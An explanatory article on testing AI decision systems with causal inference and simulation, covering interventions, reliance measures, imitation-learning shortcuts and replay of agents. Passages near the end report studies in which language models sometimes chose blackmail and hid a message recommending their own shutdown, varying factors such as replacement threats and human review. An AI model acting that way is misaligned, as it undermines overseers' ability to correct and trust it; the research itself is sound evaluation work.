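# Testing AI decision systems with causal inference and simulation

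## What does it mean for a system to rely on the right causal factors?

Causal testing is a family of methods for finding out which features of a situation an AI system's decisions depend on. It applies to decision systems, which are learned models or agents that output a choice or an action, such as a driving plan, a purchase or a shortlist of job applicants. The tester changes one feature (a factor), leaves the others as they were, and records whether the decision changes. Much of this work uses simulators, where the tester knows the rules that produce each situation and can alter them one at a time. The theory comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that distinguishes causation from correlation.

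Such tests are needed because training usually scores a model only on its answers, not on how it reached them. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a 2018 case in which Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. They found that the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position helped predict how common the disease was. More X-rays from the same hospitals would have the same tokens in the same places, so the network could score well on them without exposing the problem. The token is a shortcut, a factor the system relies on that correlates with the right answer in training but may not elsewhere.

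### Correlation, intervention and counterfactual

Two variables can vary together because one affects the other or because a third variable, called a confounder, affects both. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) gives an example involving aspirin. People who take a higher dose can have longer headaches on average, even when aspirin helps, because their headaches were worse to begin with. Among people whose headaches are about equally severe, those who take a higher dose have shorter headaches on average.

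A causal graph is a drawing of such relations, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A structural causal model (SCM) adds an equation for each variable, which tells how its direct causes and some random noise produce it. Take a lender's records of past borrowers, in an artificially simple world with two levels of income and two postcodes, A and B:

- income = high or low, by the toss of a fair coin
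- postcode = A if income is high and B if it is low, except that noise swaps the two in 5% of cases
- repayment = yes if income is high, no if it is low

The graph has an arrow from income to postcode and another from income to repayment, so income confounds the relationship between postcode and repayment. In the records, 95% of borrowers in postcode A repaid, but living there did not cause them to repay.

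The notation do(X = x) stands for an intervention that sets X to the value x from outside. The constant x replaces the equation for X, every other equation stays the same, and the arrows into X disappear from the graph. Under do(postcode = A), everybody lives in postcode A whatever they earn, and half of them repay, so P(repay | do(postcode = A)) is 0.5. P(repay | postcode = A) is 0.95, and the difference is entirely due to confounding.

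*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions by the information needed to answer them. Association questions are about what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. For example, sales records are enough to show that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention questions are about what would happen if somebody acted, such as if a shop doubled a price. Past sales alone cannot answer that question, because the price may have risen before for reasons that no longer apply. Counterfactual questions are about a single past case, such as whether aspirin stopped a particular headache.

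A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but the reverse is not true, however large the data set. Pearl points out that even a controlled experiment is not enough to answer counterfactual questions, since nobody can give a patient a drug and then go back and observe the same patient without it. This is much less of an obstacle with software, because a tester can restart a simulated episode with the same random noise and change one factor.

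### Measuring reliance

Reliance is the change in a system's decision when a tester changes one factor by intervention:

reliance on C = E[f(X) | do(C = c')] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Here f is the system, X is the situation as the system receives it, and f(X) is the decision written as a number, such as 1 for approving a loan and 0 for refusing it. C is the factor, c and c' are two of its values, and E is the average over situations. Goyal, Feder and colleagues introduced this measure for image classifiers in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019). Statisticians call it the average treatment effect.

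Skewed training data can allow a network to rely on the wrong feature, but only an intervention shows whether it does. In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. They then switched the colour of the bar in each test image without changing its position or width. The network's answers stayed the same, so its reliance on colour was zero. A rival explanation method based on correlations gave colour an importance score of 1.0.

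Because the formula is an average, opposite changes can cancel out. If a new floor colour makes a robot switch half of its left turns to right and an equal number of right turns to left, average reliance is zero even though many decisions have changed. The formula also assumes that the tester can change one factor alone. Goyal and colleagues note that this may not be possible when factors are mutually exclusive.

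Judging whether a system relies on the right factors involves two causal structures. One is in the world and produces the outcome (income determines repayment). The other is inside the system and produces its decision (the model may use income, postcode or both). *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the distinction "crucial but easily overlooked". Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make it explicit by separating the true features of an object from the copies fed into the algorithm. The inputs cause the output regardless of how the true features affect one another. A tester who can set the inputs can therefore measure the system's reliance on them without a causal graph of the world, and needs one only to judge whether that reliance is justified.

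Janzing and colleagues give an example of a function that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. The two inputs always agree in the data. Observing that the second input is 1 therefore raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, but setting it to 1 leaves the expected output at 1/2. An explanation method based on observing inputs rather than setting them attributes half of the result to the second input, even though that input has no effect on the output.

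The lender's records illustrate the same point with more realistic numbers. Suppose one model approves everyone in postcode A and another approves everyone with a high income. A tester runs both models on the records, then reassigns each applicant's postcode by coin toss and runs them again.

| | Model that reads only postcode | Model that reads income |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the records | 95% | 100% |
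| Right once a coin toss sets the postcode | 50% | 100% |
| Gap in approval rates between A and B, on the records | 100 points | 90 points |
| Reliance on postcode | 1 | 0 |

Assigning postcode by coin toss removes the effect of income on postcode, so the two now agree only half the time and the postcode model does no better than chance. The approval gap can be misleading. On the records, the income model approves 95% of applicants in A and 5% of those in B, which looks like a preference for A, but the model doesn't use postcode at all. If income and postcode had agreed in every record, both models would have scored 100% on the records, and their accuracy there could not have distinguished them.

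Suppose the tester sets income instead. Income influences where people live, so do(income = high) puts 95% of applicants in postcode A and do(income = low) puts 5% there. Changing income from low to high raises the postcode model's approval rate by 90 points, although the model does not take income as an input. This is the total effect of income on the decision, which counts every causal path. The direct effect, with postcode held fixed, is zero.

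Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the difference between total and direct effects with a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. Its total effect depends on how likely the women who take it would be to become pregnant without it, while its direct effect is a biological relation that should hold across societies. Disputes over hiring discrimination also concern direct effects. In 1996, a United States appeals court framed the question as whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of another race "and everything else had been the same".

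Keeping the intermediate variables "the same" can mean two things. Pearl's controlled direct effect holds them at values the analyst chooses, while the natural direct effect holds them at the values they would have had without the change. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero, because the patient would not have taken aspirin without it, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin given is not zero. A figure for a system's reliance on a factor is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states which causal paths it includes.

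### Three senses of "right"

Calling a factor the right one for a decision may mean that it causes the outcome, that the designer or the law permits its use, or that its link with the outcome will hold wherever the system is used. Machine-learning researchers seldom mean the first. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations, the field's term for correlations a model should not use, and recorded why each paper considered them a problem. In 44% of the papers, the objection was that the correlation would fail on new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it did harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it (a paper could count in more than one category). Twelve papers, or 4%, used a causal definition.

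The senses often agree. Diagnosis is the standard case in which they differ, because a doctor reasons from symptoms, which are effects of the disease. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues observed in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that learning problems need not involve predicting an effect from its cause. A model that diagnoses from symptoms is right to rely on factors that do not cause the outcome.

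Whether such a link holds in a new population is a separate question. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer predictor moved from one group of patients to another with a different skin tone. One symptom looks different depending on skin tone, but a second may look the same. If it does, a model that uses the second symptom along with the known causes can predict better in the new group than a model that uses only the causes. If its appearance also changes, only the causes are safe to use. The graph of causes and symptoms doesn't show whether the second symptom changes, so someone has to know or find out what differs between the groups.

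Causal features do not always predict more reliably in new settings. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt took 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and trained some models on all available features and others only on features that influence the outcome. The models with all features were always more accurate, both in the domain they were trained on and in new ones, and their accuracy fell no more in new domains than that of the causal models. A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), attributes the result to non-causal features that happened to be stable. It also objects that several of the supposedly causal features had an unstable relation to the outcome, which the study had not checked beforehand. That is a fair criticism of the study as a test of causal theory, but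 practitioners still cannot assume that a list of causes is also a list of dependable features. Causal knowledge seems to help most when the setting changes a lot, which Kostin and colleagues also derive for linear models.

A factor can be right in both of the other senses and still not be permitted. If employers in some region pay women less, sex affects income and, through income, loan repayment, and it may do so for decades. A legislature can still forbid lenders to consider an applicant's sex.

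### Causal confusion in imitation learning

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is the best-known causal treatment of this worry in the training of robots and self-driving cars. Imitation learning trains a system to act by copying an expert. Its simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's recorded action from what the expert could see. The paper opens with two imagined cars whose networks have the same design. Network A receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, and network B receives the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on.

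More information makes A worse because braking lasts for a while, so in the recordings a lit light at one moment is an excellent predictor of braking at the next. It is also a far simpler predictor than a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes this as confounding, because the hazard on the road makes the expert brake and so is the common cause of the light and the braking. The correlation holds in any recording of the expert, including recordings held back for testing. It breaks when the network drives, because the light now depends on the network's own actions. If the network has not begun to brake, the light stays off and provides no cue to start.

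De Haan and colleagues cited driving results that Wang and colleagues had obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network received the car's past positions and another did not. The network with the history predicted held-out expert actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove worse, covering a distance of 144.92 against 268.95 and colliding 6.49 times against 3.38. The collision counts varied widely, and nobody had intervened on the history alone, so the results show the symptom of causal confusion but don't isolate its cause.

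Their own experiments came closer to a controlled comparison. They used two simple control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games, and added the expert's previous action to the input. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Networks with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the performance of networks without it, or never matched it. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted held-out expert moves better but earned lower rewards. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's current action, while one of the true causes shared only 0.377, so choosing between them by strength of correlation would have led to the wrong variable.

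They proposed to fix this by experiment. Each of n input variables may or may not cause the expert's action, so there are 2^n possible graphs. They trained a single network to act under any of these graphs by masking inputs at random and indicating to the network which ones were masked. To find the right mask, they either ran the network with different masks and compared the total reward of each run, or asked the expert what to do in the states where the masked versions' actions differed most. They used a linear regression to score each variable separately, so they did not have to try every combination.

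After tens of episodes of acting and comparing rewards on MountainCar and Hopper, the system had found the true causes and performed nearly as well as the uncontaminated network. GAIL, a rival method that trains a system to match whole stretches of expert behaviour, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. DAgger, in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards. Querying the expert did not help on the Atari games. The method also depends on inputs that keep the factors separate. When the team mixed the MountainCar variables together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The team acknowledged that they had tested the remedy only in simple synthetic settings.

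In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accepted that the networks failed but disputed that a hidden confounder was the cause. They argued that the networks in these experiments could observe the previous action, so it was not hidden, and that with unlimited data covering every state, a sufficiently flexible network would recover the expert's behaviour by plain cloning. They attributed the failures to covariate shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use, which feedback makes worse. A network that errs on a small share ε of the expert's states drifts into states the expert rarely visited and errs more there, so its errors over T steps can add up to as many as T²ε instead of Tε. They conceded that where a cause really is hidden, the causal account is correct and no amount of data will help. The disagreement affects the choice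 of remedy but matters less for testing, because a tester can switch the brake light on while the road stays the same and see whether the car brakes.

Later work found the same pattern outside driving. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which a system had to infer a reward function from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours, and relied on the wrong features even with many comparisons. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) still described this family of failures as "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem", with a separate fix for each instance.

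Guo and colleagues also proved that a new shortcut can arise in robots that combine a large fixed model with a small module trained on a human operator's corrections. The module learns to predict the operator's action minus the large model's action. If it also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and it then has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from scratch. More data cannot help, because the shortcut is an exact solution of the training problem. When they withheld that input, two hours of human corrections raised the success rate on a real plug-insertion task from 10.0% to 53.3%.

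## How does a causal experiment on an agent in a simulator work?

A tester with a simulator can look for a shortcut directly by changing the suspected factor and running the agent again. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) set out a general procedure for this in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* and tried it on six small problems. Their agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to move around grid worlds, which are small boards of tiles. In each experiment, the analyst did not know how the trainer had produced the agents or look inside the networks.

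### Seed, rewind and branch

Chance usually enters an episode in several places. The environment may put objects in random positions, and the agent may choose among actions with certain probabilities. Déletang and colleagues move all of this chance into one quantity, ω, the seed from which a program generates its pseudo-random numbers. Four equations then determine each step t:

- world state: w_t = W(w_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, ω)
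- observation: o_t = O(w_t, ω)
- memory: m_t = M(m_{t−1}, o_t, ω)
- action: a_t = A(m_t, ω)

The world changes in response to the agent's last action, then the agent receives an observation of the new state, updates its memory and acts. Together, the equations for these steps form an SCM of the whole episode, with ω as the noise, and one run through them is a rollout.

Fixing the random seed makes the simulation deterministic, so the analyst can rewind a rollout to any step and replay it with exactly the same result. The analyst can also change one thing at that step, such as the position of a reward, and let the run continue. This creates a branch that shares its past with the original rollout, so any later difference between the two is due to the change. To estimate the effect of an intervention in general, the analyst repeats this with many seeds and counts the outcomes.

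The experiments typically used 1,000 rollouts. From each one, the analyst records a few variables, such as where the reward was and which way the agent went, and draws a causal graph that connects them. The analyst then uses the counts to estimate the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The estimates start from a flat prior, which for a variable with two values means adding one to each count. If an agent turned left in 250 out of 250 rollouts, the estimated probability of turning left would be (250 + 1)/(250 + 2) = 0.996, which is probably why that number appears so often in the results.

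Some interventions force an event that would never happen otherwise, such as lava appearing next to the agent. Ordinary rollouts contain no data on what follows, so the analyst has to start new rollouts from the altered state. Once the causal model is complete, software can compute the answers to questions about associations, interventions and counterfactuals. The team recommends checking those answers in the simulator, since the causal graph may be wrong.

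### The grass-and-sand maze

The first experiment uses a T-shaped maze. The agent walks up the stem and turns left or right, and a reward pill lies at one end. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor type indicated which end held the pill, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor type and pill location. The paper's description pairs sand with a pill on the left, but in the results agent A turned left on grass, so its training mazes presumably paired grass with left and sand with right.

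The causal graph has four variables: the pill's location R, the floor F, the end T that the agent chooses, and an unobserved confounder C, which stands for whatever made the floor and the pill's location correlate. Arrows run from C to R and F, and from R and F to T. The analyst wants to know how much R and F each affect T.

In each rollout, the simulator used one of the two usual mazes, and the team chose at random whether to move the pill to the other end. They also set the floor at random and recorded which way the agent turned.

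| Probability that the agent goes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| left, when the pill is seen on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| right, when the pill is seen on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| left, under do(pill = left) | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| right, under do(pill = right) | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| left, under do(floor = grass) | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| right, under do(floor = sand) | 0.987 | 0.497 |

The first two rows do not distinguish the agents, because both collect nearly every pill. The other rows show how much each agent relies on each factor. Moving the pill from right to left raises agent A's probability of going left from 0.527 (1 − 0.473) to 0.536, so its reliance on the pill is 0.009. Its reliance on the floor is 0.983. Agent B's reliance is 0.992 on the pill and 0.012 on the floor.

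The figure of 0.536 comes from the adjustment formula, which follows from the graph in three steps. The first step splits the probability by type of floor:

P(T = l | do(R = l)) = Σ_f P(T = l | F = f, do(R = l)) · P(F = f | do(R = l))

Next, moving the pill does not change the floor, since no arrow runs from R to F and the intervention cuts the arrow from C to R. The last term is therefore just P(F = f), the overall share of mazes with that floor. Finally, C can affect the agent's choice only through the pill and the floor. Among mazes with the same floor, it therefore makes no difference whether the analyst put the pill on the left or found it there, and do(R = l) can become R = l:

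P(T = l | do(R = l)) = Σ_f P(T = l | F = f, R = l) · P(F = f)

The ordinary conditional probability P(T = l | R = l) is the same sum with P(F = f | R = l) in place of P(F = f). In the unaltered mazes, a pill on the left always comes with grass, so grass gets all the weight and agent A looks almost perfect. The adjustment formula weights each floor by how common it is overall, so it also counts mazes with a left-hand pill on sand. No unaltered maze has that combination, so the analyst moves pills to get the data the formula requires.

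The team does not report how common each floor was, but the results leave little room. Let g be the share of mazes with grass, x the probability that agent A goes left when the pill is on the left but the floor is sand, and y the probability that it goes right when the pill is on the right but the floor is grass. Then, to a close approximation:

- 0.536 = 0.996g + x(1 − g)
- 0.473 = 0.987(1 − g) + yg

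g cannot be exactly one half, because y would then be −0.041. To keep x and y from being negative, g must lie between about 0.521 and 0.538. A fair coin could produce such a value, since about one in five batches of 1,000 tosses strays from one half by at least 0.021. With g = 0.53, x and y are both about 0.017, and both stay below 0.04 throughout the permitted range. So when the floor and the pill disagree, agent A almost never reaches the pill. Its score of 0.536 mostly reflects how many mazes in the sample had grass, rather than partial attention to the pill.

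Moving the pill is enough to show that something is wrong with agent A. Identifying the floor as the cause takes a second hypothesis and a second intervention, and the team warns that this step can be much harder.

### Memory and reward location

In another maze, a tile at the start indicates where the reward is, with grass for left and sand for right. The agent can see only one tile in each direction, so it has to carry this information down a wide corridor. Two agents, one with a memory layer and one without, both reached the correct end at least 97% of the time.

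An agent without memory can reach the correct end by walking to the left or right wall as soon as it sees the cue and then following that wall. To test for this, the team let each agent take three steps and then pushed it to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. For the agent without memory, the probability fell from 0.990 to 0.107 after a grass cue and from 0.977 to 0.004 after a sand cue. It nearly always went to the wrong end, whereas it should have been right about half the time if the push had merely confused it. This is strong evidence that the agent was using its position in place of memory.

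The third experiment tested where in a room two agents could find a reward. One agent had trained with rewards anywhere in the room, and the other with rewards only in the southern quadrant. When tested with rewards only in the south, they scored 0.988 and 0.965, respectively. When the team moved the reward around the room, the first agent scored at least 0.985 in every quadrant. The second scored 0.986 in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north.

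The team thinks performance falls with distance from the training area. This fits the poor result in the north but doesn't explain the gap between west and east. Averaging the four quadrants would have given about 0.61 and hidden both the reliable region and the worst one. The team suggests dividing the room more finely to locate the failures.

### An effect along one path

An experiment can test whether a factor affects the result through a particular intermediate step. In the key-and-door experiment, an agent has to reach a reward behind a door, which is open in some episodes and closed in others. A closed door opens only if the agent has picked up a key. Agent A trained with both kinds of door, and agent B only with closed ones. Both usually get the reward (0.977 for A and 0.991 for B). The analyst wants to know whether the state of the door (D) affects the reward (R) by changing whether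 the agent takes the key (K). In the graph, this is the path D → K → R.

Observation alone understates how much agent A depends on the key. The agent gets the reward with probability 0.974 when it takes the key and 0.989 when it does not, which makes the key look useless. But agent A skips the key almost only when the door is open, so the door confounds the comparison. When the analyst controls whether the agent has the key, the probability of reward is 0.979 with it and 0.497 without it. The 0.497 is about what one would expect if agent A, without the key, succeeds whenever the door is open and fails whenever it is closed.

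To measure the effect along the path, the team chained the two links together:

f(D = d) = Σ_k P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) · P(K = k | do(D = d))

Agent A takes the key with probability 0.998 when the door is closed and 0.513 when it is open. This gives:

- f(closed) = 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978
- f(open) = 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744

The difference, 0.234, is the effect along the path, and it equals the product of the effects on the two links, 0.485 × 0.482. Agent B almost always takes the key, whether the door is open or closed (the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.996), so its path effect is only 0.001, even though the key greatly affects its success. Without the key, its probability of getting the reward is 0.334. If half the doors were open, agent B must also have failed in about a third of the open rooms, where it did not need a key.

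The total effect of the door on agent A's success is small and has the opposite sign. Agent A gets the reward with probability 0.960 when the door is closed and 0.995 when it is open. A closed door blocks the way but also makes the agent fetch the key, and these two effects nearly cancel. A tester who looked only at success rates would conclude that the door hardly matters.

The team's figure of 0.234 is an average of the key's effect over open and closed doors. Pearl's natural indirect effect, the counterpart of the natural direct effect, changes only whether the agent takes the key and leaves the door as it was. For agent A, that effect should be close to zero in rooms with an open door, where the key is useless, and about 0.47 in rooms with a closed one. The team's figure supports the claim that agent A responds to the door by fetching the key, but it doesn't measure how much fetching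 the key helps in either kind of room.

### Unknown causes and unrepeatable episodes

The experiments so far assume that the analyst knows the direction of causation, but in the fifth the analyst has to infer it. A red and a blue agent step left or right at the same moment. One leads and the other copies it, with a mismatch in about one step in ten. Observation alone doesn't reveal which one leads, so the probability that blue leads stays at 0.5. The team then forced red to step left. If blue is the leader, it still goes right half the time, whereas an imitator would rarely go right. After seeing blue go right, the probability that blue leads rises to 0.823. After seeing blue go left, it falls only to 0.361, since a leader would also have gone left half the time.

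Sometimes an analyst has a record of an episode but cannot rerun it, perhaps because the system is proprietary or acts in the real world. The last experiment has two rooms behind gates, each with a red and a green pill, and only one gate opens. The analyst sees an unknown agent take the red pill from the left room and asks what it would have done had the right gate opened instead. The team trained one agent to prefer red pills and another to prefer green ones, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be either. Given this single observation, the probability that the agent prefers red is 0.996, and the probability that it would have taken the red pill in the other room is 0.992.

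That confidence depends on the assumption that only two types of agent exist. An agent that took the nearest pill might have acted the same way in the left room, but the model assigns it zero probability. The team acknowledges that such counterfactual claims need a suitable population of reference agents and that nobody can verify them empirically.

### What the simulator adds to field data

A physics simulator can run the same episode twice with one difference. Logs from the field may contain many similar episodes, but never such a pair. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a method in which the software saves the complete physical state and restores it into two or more branches, whose pasts are identical to the last bit.

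A simulator also lets the tester separate factors that always occur together, such as the pill and the floor, and put an agent in situations it would never enter by itself. In the memory test, for example, the tester pushes the agent toward the wrong wall, because an agent that always follows the correct one would never show what it does there.

When a tester forces an unusual situation, the agent may respond to the strangeness of the change instead of the factor under test. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in language models that write out their reasoning before they act. In a scenario where the models sometimes chose blackmail, the researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning. Handwritten sentences had little effect on how often the models went on to blackmail. The effects were much larger when the researchers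 instead resampled the model at that point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning, and for some of these meanings the blackmail stopped completely. About a quarter of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the reasoning right after them, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. A tester who used only handwritten edits would have underestimated how much the reasoning influenced the decision.

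### Automating the search for hypotheses

Déletang and colleagues thought the main difficulty was choosing hypotheses and experiments. In their maze, it is easy to see that the floor might matter, but real systems have far more candidate factors, and the team did not know how to automate the search. They kept the worlds tiny for clarity and argued that the same methods apply to more complex ones, given suitable controls. They also built the flaws into the agents by restricting their training or leaving out a memory layer. The experiments therefore show that the procedure can confirm a suspected flaw, which is easier than discovering an unexpected one.

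*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces CEMA, a program that explains the decisions of a simulated self-driving car. CEMA rewinds to a moment before the decision, simulates many ways the traffic could have developed, and ranks features of the other vehicles' behaviour by how well they predict whether the car makes the same decision. In one case, it attributed a lane change to the vehicle ahead being slower and braking. CEMA needs a model that can simulate traffic, but it doesn't need a causal graph drawn in advance. But its ranking is weaker evidence than a single controlled change, because it can credit several features that tend to occur together in the simulated traffic even if the car responds to only one of them.

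Language models can now propose and run the experiments. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHIVE, a system that collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. An investigator agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge scores how well the results support the investigator's explanation. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2.

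In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently inferred the range from the original parameter names, but the arithmetic produced a different one.

This largely answers the worry about human ingenuity, at least for text prompts, where edits are easy to make. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit and do not treat the written explanations as ground truth, because many of them probably leave out causes or are partly wrong. They also filter out edits that change several things at once. In a further test, they checked whether tools that read a model's internal activations could help another agent predict these effects. None of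 the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone, so running the experiment still seems to be the better method where possible.

Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, also builds the scenarios automatically. An auditor model sends messages, invents tools and their results, and can roll a conversation back to try something else.

### Many factors at once

Déletang and colleagues reported their sample sizes but no confidence intervals, and they noted that estimates from limited samples could understate the probability of a failure. They also changed only one or two factors in each experiment. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute addressed both limits in *Propensity Inference*, a much larger study of language models. They varied 12 factors across 11 simulated environments and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. The factors included whether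 the model faced replacement, whether humans would review its actions, and the scenario's date. The outcome was whether the model did something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting it down.

Rewinding and changing one factor at a time would have measured each effect against a single background. The team instead drew the value of every factor at random and independently in each sample, so that no factor confounded another. They then fitted a logistic regression:

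log-odds of the action = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is a baseline for each model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. The team reported 95% intervals around the effects. The equation adds each factor's effect separately, so it would not show a factor that matters only in combination with another.

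The way a tester designs the environments can bias even a large experiment. The team typically saw no misbehaviour at first and had to modify the scenarios until some appeared. Suppose a tester adjusts a scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the tester selected the version with the threat for its unusually high rate of misbehaviour. To reduce this problem, the team tried each modification on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors.

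### Replaying language-model agents

Exact replay is harder with large language models than in a grid world. Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, the same request can produce different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different texts. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can slightly change the sum, which occasionally changes a word. After the engineers rewrote the calculations to use the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

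Most testers who use a hosted model cannot make that change, so they have to compare distributions of outcomes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats an agent's run as an SCM to find which step caused a failure, such as a refund that a customer-service agent should not have issued. The method restores the conversation to just before a step, lets the model choose again, and runs the agent forward many times. If the refund becomes less likely, the original choice at that step may have helped cause it.

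A new choice at one step also leads to new choices at every later step. An early, irrelevant step can therefore appear to have an effect only because the agent gets another chance at the decision that mattered. To avoid this, Shah picks the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome by a statistically clear margin, after which the failure is effectively settled.

The rule does not work when two mistakes cause a failure only in combination. For such cases, Shah uses Shapley values, which divide the total effect by averaging each step's contribution over different combinations of the other steps. In an artificial example with two equally responsible steps and one irrelevant one, the method assigned them 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, compared with a true total of 0.91. The tests used small artificial models with known causes, so they don't show how well the method works on long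 runs.

An agent may also succeed on a second attempt by luck. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), Canale and Soulis add a placebo to account for this. They recorded language-model agents failing at tasks in the simulated back office of an online shop. This environment is deterministic, so their software can repeat the recorded actions and check that every observation is identical before it intervenes. A second model reads the whole failed run, chooses one step and proposes a different action. The original agent then continues five times from the new action and five times from its own action, which is the placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

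The researchers tested 13 models on 62 failures, after excluding runs in which the agent often recovered without help. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. When the researchers made a strong model correct the final step instead of letting it choose which step to correct, its score fell by 17.1 points, so the decisive mistake often came earlier. Canale and Soulis caution that an action can rescue a run without correcting the original cause of the failure, because a later step may offer another way to repair the damage.

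## How is an environment with a known causal structure built?

Déletang and colleagues could separate the pill from the floor because they controlled how their simulator combined the two. Designing an environment with such control takes six steps. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) describes a grid world small enough to illustrate them. The agent eats food to stay alive and collects keys to open chests, which give a reward. Keys seem to improve its health, but only food does.

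### The design procedure

1. Choose the variables. The grid world has the agent's health, the food it eats, the keys it holds, the chests it opens, and a button that switches a lamp on and off.
2. Draw the graph. Arrows run from food to health, from keys to opening a chest, from there to the reward, and from the button to the lamp. No arrow runs from keys to health.
3. Write the mechanisms and the noise. Health falls at every step and rises when the agent eats. Opening a chest uses up a key. As noise, food sometimes appears in cells that contain none.
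4. Make a chosen pair correlate in training. On one map, the agent has to pick up a key before it can reach the food. On another, the food lies near the key and the chest is far away. Either way, the agent usually has a key when it eats.
5. Expose every variable to intervention. The tester needs a command that sets the number of keys, for example.
6. Break the correlation at test. The tester gives food to an agent that has no key, and keys to an agent that has no food.

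Volodin and colleagues used this world to test whether a program could work out the causal graph from an agent's rollouts. The program used linear regression to predict each variable from the values of all variables one step earlier, and drew an arrow wherever the weight was large. It found the true graph when everything on the map was placed at random, even if the agent moved at random, but almost never found it on the two maps with the planted correlation. This was partly because of noise in what the agent saw. It sometimes saw food that wasn't there, so food and a key together predicted better health more accurately than food alone.

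The team then rewarded the agent for reaching situations that the current graph predicted badly. The agent began to eat without holding a key, and the program found the true graph more often. This experiment tested graph discovery and doesn't show whether any agent relied on keys. To test that, one could remove the chests, lower the agent's health, put food on one side and a key on the other, and see which way the agent goes.

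The correlation between keys and health comes from the map and the agent's route, not from any equation in this world, so an agent that plays differently will encounter a different correlation. A designer who uses the layout to create a shortcut correlation therefore has to measure it in actual rollouts.

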